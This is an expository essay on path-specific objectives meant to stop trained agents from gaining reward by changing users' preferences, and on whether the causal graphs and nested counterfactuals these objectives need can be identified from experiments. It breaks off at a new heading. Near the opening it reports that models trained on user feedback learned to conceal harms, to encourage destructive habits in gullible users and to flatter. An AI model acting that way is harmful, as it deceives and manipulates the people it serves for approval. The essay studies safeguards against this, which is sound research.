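# Can the causal structure behind path-specific anti-manipulation objectives be learned from data?

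## What does a path-specific objective assume about a person?

A path-specific objective gives an artificial agent credit, during training, for only some of the consequences of its actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more of a numerical reward. When the reward comes from a person, as a click or a thumbs-up, the agent can increase it by giving the person more of what they want or by changing what they want so that they become easier to please. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes using such an objective to reward good service and disregard whatever the agent gains by changing preferences. To specify it, a designer needs a diagram of causes and effects that represents the person's preferences as a separate variable, with known arrows into and out of it. Whether evidence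 can supply that diagram or the designer has to assume it depends on what the diagram contains.

This problem has occurred in experiments, although the evidence for it is uneven. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, the user was wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good time and rated the model's later messages more highly. During training, the model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users took the harmful step. In other conversations, where the model played a therapist, it learned to encourage destructive habits in gullible users while giving everyone else proper advice, even when gullible users made up only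 2% of the population. The simulated users were also language models, and Williams and colleagues themselves call the smoking set-up unrealistic. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training teaches a model to manipulate users when doing so increases its reward.

A milder case reached the public in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

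A flattering chatbot can change people's attitudes while making them more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with the other participants, those who got a flattering chatbot were more certain they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to return. Recommender systems can also raise engagement while changing opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of the social network X to a chronological or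 an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on party identification, and switching the algorithm off for its existing users had no comparable effect on opinions.

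In both studies, approval or engagement rose and the person changed, but neither study shows that the change in the person caused the rise. A path-specific objective is about that causal link.

### Causal graphs and the test for an incentive

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. This affects attendance, which affects test results, and it may also affect test results directly. The graph therefore has arrows from "online" to "attendance", from "attendance" to "results", and from "online" to "results".

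The graph alone does not show how large these effects are. For each variable, a structural causal model adds a function that computes the variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and a random input that stands for everything the model leaves out. The random inputs are independent of one another, and their values determine the values of all the other variables. To represent an intervention, such as forcing the lecture online, the modeller replaces that variable's function with a constant.

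With such a model, one can also ask what the test results would be if the lecture stayed in the hall but attendance dropped to A(online), the level it would have if the lecture were online. These results are a nested counterfactual, because the format keeps its real value while attendance takes the value it would have under a different format. Comparing them with the actual results isolates the effect the online format has through attendance and leaves out any direct effect of the format on results.

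*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this machinery to agents using causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with three kinds of node: decisions, which the agent sets; utilities, whose sum it maximises; and ordinary variables. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses which posts to show, the posts influence the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks, which are the utility. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if controlling X is a means for it to gain utility. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, expected utility changes when X is replaced by X(d), the value X would have had under some other decision d, while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made.

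The graph is enough to show where such an incentive can arise, even if the functions are unknown. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X(d) equals X and the replacement changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, the replacement can change X but not utility. For the other half of the proof, Carey and colleagues build a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it and all other variables equal zero. The decision then determines utility by way of X, so the incentive exists in at least one model that fits the graph.

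"Admits" is therefore a weak term, because a path shows only that some assignment of functions would create the incentive, not how strong the incentive is in the case at hand. The absence of a path is more useful because it rules the incentive out for every assignment of functions. Researchers still use the test to rule out incentives. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that confines an agent to the near-term results of each action and an overseer's approval of it, and applies the criterion to prove that the agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards.

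When applied to the recommender, the test finds the path from posts through opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. Opinions may still shift, but the agent gets no reward for shifting them. This works only if the model accurately describes the original user and has not absorbed the effect of earlier posts. Carey and colleagues also require that no other variable serve as a proxy for the protected one. This condition matters a good deal for people, because if a user's mood changes along with their opinions and only opinions are off limits, an agent that influences mood may behave in much the same way as one that influences opinions.

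All of this requires the analyst to know the causal graph beforehand. Everitt and colleagues concede this, but reply that the causal relationships often follow from design choices. That is a fair answer for the arrow from clicks to reward, which an engineer put there. It does not cover the arrows from a post to an opinion or from an opinion to a click, because these depend on how a person responds, which no engineer designed.

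### Which parts of the world are delicate

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the remedy, and begin by defining what an agent should leave alone. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for (subtle) and deliberate action on it can easily do harm (manipulable).

On their account, a state can be subtle for five reasons. First, there may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or it may be wrong to codify one; their example is a system that systematically steers people's beliefs, preferences and political views. Second, a ranking may exist, but nobody may trust the designers to describe it. Third, the reward may be impossible to enforce, as when an agent could tamper with the mechanism that hands out reward, which would then no longer punish the tampering. Fourth, the law may forbid the reward; for example, an agent that deliberately moved the market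 price of an asset might be committing market manipulation. Fifth, the designers may prefer a division of roles, as when judges apply the law and leave its political consequences to others. Preferences belong primarily under the first reason. Few people would want the job of writing down which tastes a platform's users ought to have, and the approach is attractive because nobody has to do it.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence something protects it only if accidental influence is harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a delicate but stable system to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live among influences that pull in many directions. This hypothesis about people is hard to confirm, because a single example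 can prove that a system is unstable but cannot prove that it is stable. In their simulated recommender, even random recommendations made preferences drift.

### Building the objective

The construction divides the state at each time step into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which is everything else that matters. The agent's action affects the next values of both S and Z. S and Z also affect each other's next values, and both affect reward. Here, Z is the preference node.

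Next, the designer marks the arrows whose effects should not count. These are all the arrows into Z from actions and from S, from the moment of decision onward. The arrows from S are included because actions can also affect Z through S. A recommender that could gain no reward by changing a user's tastes directly might still alter whom the user hears from, which is part of S, and change the tastes through those people. The designer keeps the arrows out of Z because preferences still affect clicks and the agent should still serve them. With the arrows into Z removed, no directed path leads from the action through Z to reward, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

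The cutting takes place only in the model that scores the agent. In the world the arrows remain, and posts go on changing people. The scores differ as follows, where a is the action under evaluation, π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and ā is a default action:

ordinary score of a = U(a, π, Z(a))

path-specific score of a = U(a, π, Z(ā))

U is the total reward, Z(a) is the course the delicate state would take after the real action, and Z(ā) is the course it would take after the default. Strictly, the path-specific effect also subtracts the utility of the default action itself, but that amount is the same for every a and leaves the ranking of actions alone. A designer with a complete simulator could compute the score like this:

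1. Run the simulation forward from the present with the default action, and record what happens to Z at every step.
2. Run it again with the same random inputs and the action under evaluation. Let S respond to that action, but overwrite Z at each step with the recorded values.
3. Add up the rewards from the second run.

The second run is a nested counterfactual, in which the rest of the world reacts to what the agent did while the person's preferences develop as though the agent had done something else. No real user is ever in that condition, so Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments alone cannot determine the score for effects that extend beyond a single time step.

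Taylor (2016) describes an earlier version of this idea in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and credits the original thought to Chris Olah. Taylor considers an AI whose reward depends on a program's source code. The aim was for the AI to maximise reward while ignoring any effect through that code, so that it had no reason to rewrite it. Farquhar and colleagues extend this to many time steps, and to delicate and robust parts that affect each other.

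Another safeguard, the impact measure, penalises an agent for the distance between a person's actual preferences and the preferences they would have had under some safe course of action. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that this penalty gives the agent a new reason to influence the person's preferences. It may try to stop the person from developing new interests, because those would look like impact. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by the same group (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), summarises the difference by saying that an agent with an impact measure tries to avoid change, while one with a path-specific objective just doesn't try to cause it. But this indifference is also a limitation. Ward and colleagues note that a path-specific objective does nothing about echo chambers and similar feedback loops,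 which can do damage even if the agent has no incentive to cause it.

### What would the person have been like otherwise?

The formula requires a value for Z(ā), and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get one. They consider a policy baseline the most principled. The designer picks a hypothetical policy that seems trustworthy, works out how Z would evolve under it, and uses those values in the score. This requires a simulator accurate enough to predict how the person would have changed under recommendations they never saw.

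If no such simulator exists, the designer can use a state baseline, which is an assumed rule for how Z changes from one step to the next that depends on the present state but not on any policy. For preferences, the rule describes natural development, for instance that a person comes to like their favourite topic slightly more each week. The crudest option is to freeze Z at its present value, as Everitt and colleagues do with their separately trained click predictor. Freezing requires only that someone can record the person's preferences and that these would not have changed much anyway. The second assumption is a poor one for a system that plans a year ahead for a fourteen-year-old, whose preferences are likely to change in that time.

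The imputed value must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action, or the incentive to manipulate returns. In the extreme case, where the designer fills in Z from the agent's real behaviour, the formula becomes the ordinary objective again. Within that constraint, the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one account of undisturbed human development over another.

### The person on the path

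Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small game. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route always gets the agent there, but late. The short path is fast, but a person is standing on it, and a river runs beside it. The delicate state is the person's position, which is either "path" or "river".

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
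|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and collects a reward of 10. Suppose the designers assign −11 to barging but have not managed to write this into the reward. The outcome is then worth 10 − 11 = −1 to them.

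If the person's position is instead frozen at "path", the same plan earns 0. The agent can barge, but the second run of the simulation still counts the person as standing there, so the short way is blocked. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it, as the designers wanted, even though nobody told it that pushing the person into the river is bad.

The agent still takes the person's position into account. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that takes a random action a tenth of the time, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. On its next move, the frozen value is "river", and the agent takes the short way and collects 10. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the designers subtract their penalty for the accidents. An agent that refused the short way even after an accident would do worse by the designers' standard, since the person would be in the river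 either way.

This outcome depends on the choice of default. Suppose the frozen position is replaced with an assumed rule that the person is about to jump into the river for a swim. The imagined person is then in the river at the next step whatever the agent does now. Wasting a move at the blocked path and then taking the short way scores 10, and so does barging and then taking the short way. The agent has no reason to prefer either, so it may break the tie by pushing the person into the river. Stability is supposed to cover such cases, but a person beside a river is not stable.

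The game is also easier than real applications because anyone can see where the person is standing. Its rules specify what moves the person and what the person blocks, so the graph is correct by construction. If the variable were what the person wants, it would not be directly visible, and no rules would specify its causes and effects, so the graph would not be guaranteed to be correct.

### What the designer has to bring

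Farquhar and colleagues are frank about the gap, and besides stability they list four difficulties for anyone who wants to use the method.

The designer first has to discover the causal graph, which includes defining its nodes, and the researchers write that in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality". The choice of nodes matters as much as the arrows between them, because a graph with one node for "preferences" already implies that preferences are a single thing with a boundary, and that the system may influence whatever lies outside it.

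Even when the causal graph is known, estimating the score requires a counterfactual that experiments cannot in general determine. This counterfactual can be computed in a simulation, but elsewhere it can only be approximated or computed under further assumptions.

The third difficulty is that the designer must be able to observe the delicate state at least in part, which can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs. A platform records clicks, ratings and time spent, and has to infer the preferences behind them.

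Finally, someone must decide what to treat as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their simulated recommender, they treat users' tastes as delicate and users' loyalty to the platform as robust, on the view that it is improper to try to change people's tastes but fine to win their loyalty with good service. Someone worried about compulsive use might draw the line elsewhere, and measuring the users would not show which choice was mistaken.

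To find out what evidence can do, we can sort these difficulties into three questions that allow different kinds of answers. The first, which causal theorists call effect identification, is whether an action's score can be computed from a given kind of data if the graph is right. This question has mathematical answers. The second, graph identification, is whether observation or experiment can establish which arrows exist and which way they point when nobody supplies a graph. The answers depend on what one can measure and manipulate, and on what one is willing to assume. The third is what entitles the designer to label a node "preferences" when it might be belief, mood or habit. This question remains even if some procedure has returned a graph with that node in the right place between the messages a person reads and the ratings they give.

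In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were less willing to repair a quarrel after talking to a flattering chatbot. They may have come to care less about the other person, which would be a change of value, or they may have cared as much as before but now thought they had nothing to apologise for, which would be a change of belief. They also became more convinced that they were right, which favours the second explanation without excluding the first. The distinction affects what the objective rewards. If a designer puts only values into Z and leaves beliefs in S, the chatbot can still earn approval by persuading people that they were right all along. Putting beliefs into Z as well prevents this, but it also denies the chatbot credit when a user is grateful because it corrected a mistake.

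## If the causal graph were known, could the objective be computed?

A designer who has the correct causal graph still needs each action's path-specific score to train the agent, with preferences set to what they would have been under the default. For a single time step, experiments can determine this score if the designer also accepts an assumption that no experiment on the graph's variables can check. Over more than one step, experiments cannot determine the score, however many people take part.

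### One person, two actions

The difficulty was known before it came up in AI. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, discuss a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave 552 others a booklet of tips. The organisers expected the workshops to reduce depression, partly by helping people find work. Measuring how much the workshops affect depression by other means requires knowing how depressed people would be if they attended the workshops but had whatever job status the booklet would have left them with. This is a nested counterfactual, and nobody in the trial is in that condition. Researchers can observe the job status of people who got the booklet, but not how those people would have felt after the workshops. For people who attended the workshops, researchers can observe how they felt afterwards, but not what job status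 they would have had with the booklet. Giving the same people both treatments in turn works only if the first has no lasting effects, and lasting effects on a person are what a path-specific objective is concerned with.

Averages from separate groups are sometimes enough to compute the objective. Suppose a recommender could present cycling videos in a new way, and consider a single step. One group of users sees the default presentation, and half come to like cycling. Another group sees the new presentation, and 90% come to like cycling. In the second group, 80% of those who like cycling click on the next video, as do 10% of the others. The ordinary score of the new presentation is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 clicks per user. The path-specific score uses the default group's tastes instead, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The recommender therefore gets credit for a presentation that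 cycling fans click on, but not for creating more fans.

This multiplication is valid only if the taste a user would have under the default tells us nothing about whether they would click on the new presentation if they had a particular taste. Statisticians call this cross-world independence, because it relates what a person would like in one hypothetical world to what the same person would click on in another. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that any structural causal model with independent random inputs implies it, so a designer who adopts such a model makes the assumption implicitly.

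*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) uses a hypothetical study to show how the assumption can fail without being detected. Some people in a poor region join a trial of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness. Participants are randomly assigned to receive the drug or not, and a clinic treats a side effect that can damage eyesight. Outside the trial, people choose whether to take the drug, and there is no clinic. People's keenness on medical treatment affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who accepts treatment at the clinic inside it. It doesn't affect both in either setting, so an experimenter who varies trial membership and the drug finds no hidden common cause.

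Now suppose people had access to the clinic but took the drug only if they would have chosen it outside the trial. The people who would have chosen it are also the ones who would accept treatment at the clinic, so combining the two sets of averages gives the wrong answer for their eyesight. The same error could occur for the recommender if a trait such as curiosity determined both who would come to like cycling under the default and who would click under the new presentation.

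### The recanting witness

Over several time steps, even cross-world independence is not enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which path-specific effects experiments can determine. They allow the experimenter to set any variable in the graph to any value, which for a person's preferences is already more than anyone can do. An effect is still out of reach if the graph contains a variable W, other than the action itself, that meets three conditions:

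1. A permitted path leads from the action to W.
2. A permitted path leads from W to the outcome.
3. A blocked path also leads from W to the outcome.

Avin and colleagues call W a recanting witness because the calculation requires it to respond to one action along the permitted path and to a different action along the blocked one, like a witness who changes their story. If there is no such variable and the random inputs are independent, experiments determine the effect.

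Their medical example is the AIDS drug AZT. It can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness for the effect of AZT on survival when the influence of antibiotics is blocked. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so they are not a recanting witness when the influence of painkillers is blocked.

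In the path-specific objective, the witness is the robust state S. Today's recommendation changes whom a user follows, which is part of S, and whom they follow affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's tastes (Z). The objective should count the direct effect on clicks but not the clicks gained by changing tastes. Within a single step, S has no time to influence Z before the reward arrives, which is why Farquhar and colleagues limit their warning about experiments to longer effects. The agent's next recommendation is also a witness if it depends on whom the user now follows, because it affects both clicks and tastes.

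A small example shows what the experiments leave out. After the first recommendation, each user ends up in one of two social circles, cyclists (S = 1) or gardeners (S = 0). Their taste then comes to match their circle, so Z = S. The reward is 1 if circle and taste match and 0 if they do not. Let U be the toss of a fair coin for each user, with value 0 or 1, and compare two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
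|---|---|---|
| Circle after the default action | S = U | S = U |
| Circle after the new action | S = U | S = 1 − U |
| Ordinary score of either action | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific score of the new action | 1 | 0 |

The new action changes nobody's circle in model 1 and everybody's in model 2, compared with the default. No experiment can tell the models apart, because each gives the same results in both. Whichever action the experimenter chooses, half of the users end up among cyclists, everyone's taste matches their circle, and the reward is 1. If the experimenter assigns people to a circle, their taste matches that circle. If the experimenter fixes everyone's taste and leaves the circles alone, half of the users have a taste that matches their circle.

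The path-specific score is computed with each user in the circle they would join after the new action, but with the taste they would have acquired after the default. In model 1, each user's taste matches their circle, so the score is 1. In model 2, users who would have become gardeners after the default have a gardener's taste but are now among cyclists, and everyone else has a cyclist's taste but is now among gardeners, so the score is 0.

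Both models satisfy the independence assumption from the one-step case, because the coin enters only the function for S. The experiments do not determine the joint distribution of S(a) and S(ā), the circles a user would join after the new action and after the default. If a fraction q of users would join the same circle either way, the score is q, and any value of q from 0 to 1 is consistent with the experiments.

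Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models, in which the same path-specific probability is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other. No combination of experiments solves this problem either. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an algorithm that rewrites a nested counterfactual as a sum of unnested ones and checks whether a given collection of observations and experiments determines it. The paper also proves that if the algorithm fails, no other method can succeed with the same graph and data. The algorithm fails here because the sum contains the joint probability of S(a) and S(ā).

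### Assuming how the two responses go together

A designer can fill the gap with an assumption. Avin and colleagues note that the problem does not arise in linear models. If circle and taste each added a separate amount to the reward, the designer would need only the average circle after the new action and the average taste after the default, not which circle went with which taste. But a reward for serving people's preferences can hardly take this form, because a click depends on whether the content matches the taste. If content and taste each added a separate amount, the best video to show would be the same for a cyclist and a gardener.

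Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, describe a case where such interactions are harmless. The variables follow linear equations, and the action shifts the witness by the same amount for everyone with the same background, so S(ā) determines S(a). An experiment could refute the equal-shift assumption, for instance by finding that S varies more among people with the same background after one action than after the other. But it could not confirm the assumption, because people may change places within a distribution whose shape stays the same.

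Farquhar and colleagues mention counterfactual independence, which here would have to mean that S(a) and S(ā) are independent. Under this assumption, the coin example has a definite score of 1/2. But the assumption is hard to believe about people, because it implies that knowing someone's reaction to one message would not help predict how they would have reacted to another, beyond what the designer has already recorded about them.

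### Computing the score in a simulator

Farquhar and colleagues suggest making such assumptions in a simulator, which can run the same simulated user twice. A learned simulator might not predict people accurately, but even perfect predictions would not show which assumptions are right, because Models 1 and 2 are both simulators and both match the results of every possible experiment.

The difference between them can be a single line of code. Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and puts the user among the cyclists if the number is below one half. If the run with the new action reuses both the number and the rule, the new action scores 1. If it reuses the number but the rule for the new action is "above one half", the new action scores 0. If it draws a fresh number, the new action scores 1/2 on average. A programmer might regard all three as equivalent ways to produce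 a fifty-fifty split, and tests against real data would support that view, but the choice among them determines which actions the agent learns to take.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate of Z(ā) removes the incentive to control preferences, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. The agent may still favour the wrong recommendation, because its recommendations are scored against the wrong preferences.

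### Bounds

A designer can work out every score that fits the data instead of choosing one assumption. Robins and colleagues give the tightest possible bounds for the one-step case with yes-or-no variables, without assuming cross-world independence. In the cycling example, half of the users would like cycling under the default, and 80% of all users would click on the new presentation if they liked cycling. At least 30% of users must belong to both groups, and at most 50% can. The other half would not like cycling under the default, and 10% of all users would click on the new presentation if they did not like cycling, so between 0 and 10% of users belong to both of these groups. Adding the two ranges gives a score between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.45 under independence. If 90% of users liked cycling under the default, the range would be 0.7 to 0.9, and if all of them did, it would shrink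 to a single value, 0.8.

But training needs a ranking of actions, which overlapping ranges do not provide. A designer could rank actions by their lower bounds, but this favours the default. Experiments reveal the default's score exactly, because under the default, preferences and everything else respond to the same action. Uncertainty would therefore lower every score except the default's. In the coin example, the default scores 1 and the new action scores somewhere between 0 and 1, which the designer knew before collecting any data.

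### Splitting the action into components

Robins and colleagues prefer to replace the nested counterfactual with an experiment somebody could one day run, an approach Robins and Richardson introduced in 2010. Their example is smoking, which can cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure, and that the other substances in a cigarette don't affect blood pressure. People who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but are still exposed to the other substances. Researchers can use their rate of heart attacks to learn the effect of smoking by other routes, without needing anyone to be a smoker and a non-smoker at once.

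This requires the action to have parts that someone can administer separately, each acting only along its own path. These assumptions are substantial, but a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could refute them, whereas no trial that varies only smoking and blood pressure could refute cross-world independence. The same idea also works for the river blindness study. An experimenter can open a clinic outside the trial, let people decide for themselves whether to take the drug before they hear of the clinic, and measure their eyesight.

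The counterpart for an AI system would be a message that lacks whatever changes preferences but keeps all its other effects. Such messages, if someone could write them, would settle the one-step case. They would not help with a recanting witness, because Robins and colleagues prove that data on the undivided action determine the separate effects of its two components only if no variable responds directly to both.

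Suppose one component of a recommendation acts directly on tastes and the other acts on everything else, including the user's circle. If the designer sets only the first component to its default, the user's circle still changes and their tastes adapt to it. Clicks gained in this way still earn reward, which is the loophole that cutting the arrows from S to Z was meant to close. The designer can close it by also holding the circle at its default, but then the agent gets no credit for any benefit that comes through S, such as introducing people to others they enjoy talking to. Data can determine either of these scores if the random inputs are independent. The intended score, however, requires clicks to respond to the changed circle while tastes respond to the default one, and no combination of components produces that.

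A designer might settle for the score that ignores only direct influence on tastes. Even this score normally requires data on the witness, which may be something a platform cannot see, such as a user's offline friends. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how two measured proxies can replace a hidden witness. For a user's offline circle, these might be a survey answer and a record of events attended. Each proxy must be connected to the relevant other variables only through the witness. The proxies must also be informative enough, so if the variables have a limited number of values, each proxy needs at least as many as the witness. Wu and colleagues estimate the effect that runs from an action directly to a later variable and on to the outcome. Swapping the two actions in their formula gives the designer's reduced score, though the result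 still depends on cross-world independence.

### Changing what the objective measures

Others change the definition of the effect so that data can determine it. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes a definition that works with or without a recanting witness. It objects that under the usual definition, recording an additional variable can make an effect unidentifiable. But leaving the variable out does not help, because an unrecorded circle still influences both tastes and clicks, and Robins and colleagues show that such a hidden common cause also prevents identification.

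The recanting twin, which Le and colleagues credit to Iván Díaz, is a more developed proposal. On one of the two conflicting paths, it replaces the witness with an independent random draw from the witness's values among similar people. In the coin example, each user is given the taste that a randomly chosen user would have under the default. The new action then scores 1/2 in both models, and experiments can determine that number. The default also scores 1/2 if the designer treats it the same way. An agent trained on this score would be indifferent between the two actions, although in model 2 the original definition gives the default 1 and the new action 0.

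Twin effects are zero if a path makes no difference to anyone, and they have the same sign as the original effects if the path influences everyone in the same direction. Le and colleagues simulated paths that help some people and harm others, using 320 combinations of parameters. Depending on the scenario, the two definitions ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56% of settings, with one detailed result close to 60%, and disagreed about an effect's sign in 5% to 43%. In some scenarios, the effects with conflicting signs typically differed by less than 0.05. Disagreement became more common as the correlation between the witness's two responses became more negative, and that correlation cannot be estimated from any data. These rankings compare paths, so the percentages do not measure how often an agent would choose a different action, but the disagreement has the same cause as in the coin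 example.

Farquhar and colleagues make a similar substitution in practice. Their policy baseline draws Z at random from its distribution under the trusted policy, given the present state, so the value may differ from the one the same person would have had. The size of this departure from the definition depends on how much the designer knows about each user before the agent acts. If a user's history almost determined which circle they would join after either action, a random draw would almost always give the right taste, and the bounds would be nearly equal. The coin example is the worst case, because nothing in a user's history predicts the toss. Richer user records therefore reduce the problem, but wherever users' responses remain unpredictable, part of the score still depends on how someone wrote the simulator.

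## Can experiments find the arrows between messages, beliefs and preferences?

So far, the designer has had the correct causal graph. Suppose instead that they have to discover it, but have a survey that accurately measures people's beliefs and preferences. This sets aside whether people's reports of their beliefs can be trusted, and what to do if nobody measures preferences. Even then, an experiment that varies only what an AI says cannot show whether people's preferences changed because their beliefs did. An experimenter could find out by changing only their beliefs, but this is very hard to do.

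### How causal discovery works

Causal discovery methods infer arrows from patterns in data. Suppose a chatbot shows some people a message about livestock farming (A). A survey then measures how strongly each person believes that farm animals suffer (B) and how much they value animal welfare (V). If the message affects V only through B, and nothing else influences both B and V, then among people with the same belief, knowing who saw the message does not help predict V. Statisticians call A and V conditionally independent given B.

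Two assumptions connect such patterns to graphs. Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables that can help predict it are ones it affects. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from the graph's arrows and not from effects that happen to cancel out.

These assumptions usually leave several graphs that fit the data. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt (2013) considers three variables, x, y and z, where the only independence is between x and z given y. The graphs x → y → z, x ← y ← z and x ← y → z all fit, and no amount of observational data can distinguish them. A researcher can distinguish them by setting y at random, because x then stays related to y only if the arrow runs from y to x, and the same is true of z.

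Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, report that N − 1 experiments on one variable each are always enough, and sometimes necessary, to find the arrows among N variables. For a message, a belief and a preference, that means two experiments. But this result assumes that the researcher has measured every common cause of the variables, which is implausible for people, because upbringing and temperament influence much of what they believe and want. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) point out in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* that without this assumption, a researcher cannot tell from observation alone whether one variable causes another or the two share a hidden cause.

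Faithfulness can also fail when effects cancel. The message might make people care more about animals by convincing them that animals suffer, while its preachy tone makes them care less by the same amount. *Direct Cause* (Eberhardt) gives a numerical example in which a cause raises the probability of an intermediate step from 22% to 69% but leaves the outcome at 70%, because a direct effect offsets the indirect one. Theorists defend faithfulness by proving that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of effects can vary continuously. But in a finite sample, near-cancellation is hard to distinguish from exact cancellation.

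### Three models that fit the same experiment

The designer controls the message and can assign it at random. Any difference between the groups must then come from the message, but it could have come by different routes. Let A be 1 for people who see the message and 0 for everyone else, and let U be an unmeasured trait, such as fondness for animals. Here are three models of what happens:

| | Chain | Fork | Reverse chain |
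|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows from the message | A → B → V | A → B and A → V | A → V → B |
| Belief | B = A + U | B = A + U | B = V |
| Preference | V = B | V = A + U | V = A + U |
| Survey without the message | B = V = U | B = V = U | B = V = U |
| Survey with the message | B = V = 1 + U | B = V = 1 + U | B = V = 1 + U |
| If an experimenter sets B to b | V = b | V = A + U | V = A + U |
| If an experimenter sets V to v | B = A + U | B = A + U | B = v |

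In the chain, the message convinces people that animals suffer, and they care more as a result. In the fork, the message convinces them and also makes them care directly, perhaps with a photograph of a piglet, but the belief doesn't make them care more. In the reverse chain, people start to care and then adopt a belief that justifies it. The survey answers are identical in all three, however many people take part, even though the message's effect on preferences goes entirely through belief in the chain and not at all through belief in the fork.

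Mixtures fit equally well. For any number β, the equation

V = βB + (1 − β)(A + U)

gives V = A + U when B = A + U. With β = ½, belief carries half the effect. With β = −1, the belief makes people care less, and the direct effect more than makes up for it. The experiment therefore leaves even the sign of the effect through belief undetermined. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that this is a general problem when the intermediate variable and the outcome are both yes-or-no. If researchers randomise only the treatment, the range of indirect effects that fits their data always includes zero.

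Comparing people who hold the same belief, as many researchers do to try to solve the problem, gives the wrong answer in the fork. Someone who saw the message and someone who did not can have the same belief only if the first person's U is lower by one. The message raises the first person's V by one and their lower U reduces it by one, so the message appears to have no direct effect. Adding random noise to V makes the data more realistic, but an algorithm that assumes faithfulness will still return the chain.

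That cancellation depends on A and U having the same relative weight in both equations. If V = A/2 + U instead, people with the same belief differ in V according to whether they saw the message. This difference does not prove a direct effect, because B = A + U, so the equation V = B/2 + U/2 gives the same numbers without one. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments*, warn about this practice in political science, where researchers might ask respondents whether they find a rising nuclear power threatening and then use the answers to explain their other views. They write that it "breaks" the experimental design, because the researcher randomized the treatment but not the belief.

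What the chatbot learns depends on which of the three models is true. Suppose the designer treats V as delicate and B as robust, and users give higher ratings the more strongly they hold the new belief. The path-specific objective keeps V at its default value. In the chain and the fork, B still rises, so the chatbot gets credit for changing it. In the reverse chain, B changes only through V, so it also stays at its default value and the chatbot gets no credit.

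Another designer might want to let people change their values in response to facts, and so block the direct arrow from message to preference but permit the path through belief. If users' ratings rise with V, the chatbot gets full credit for their new preference under the chain and none under the fork or the reverse chain, even though the experimental data are the same in all three cases.

### Setting a belief and nudging it

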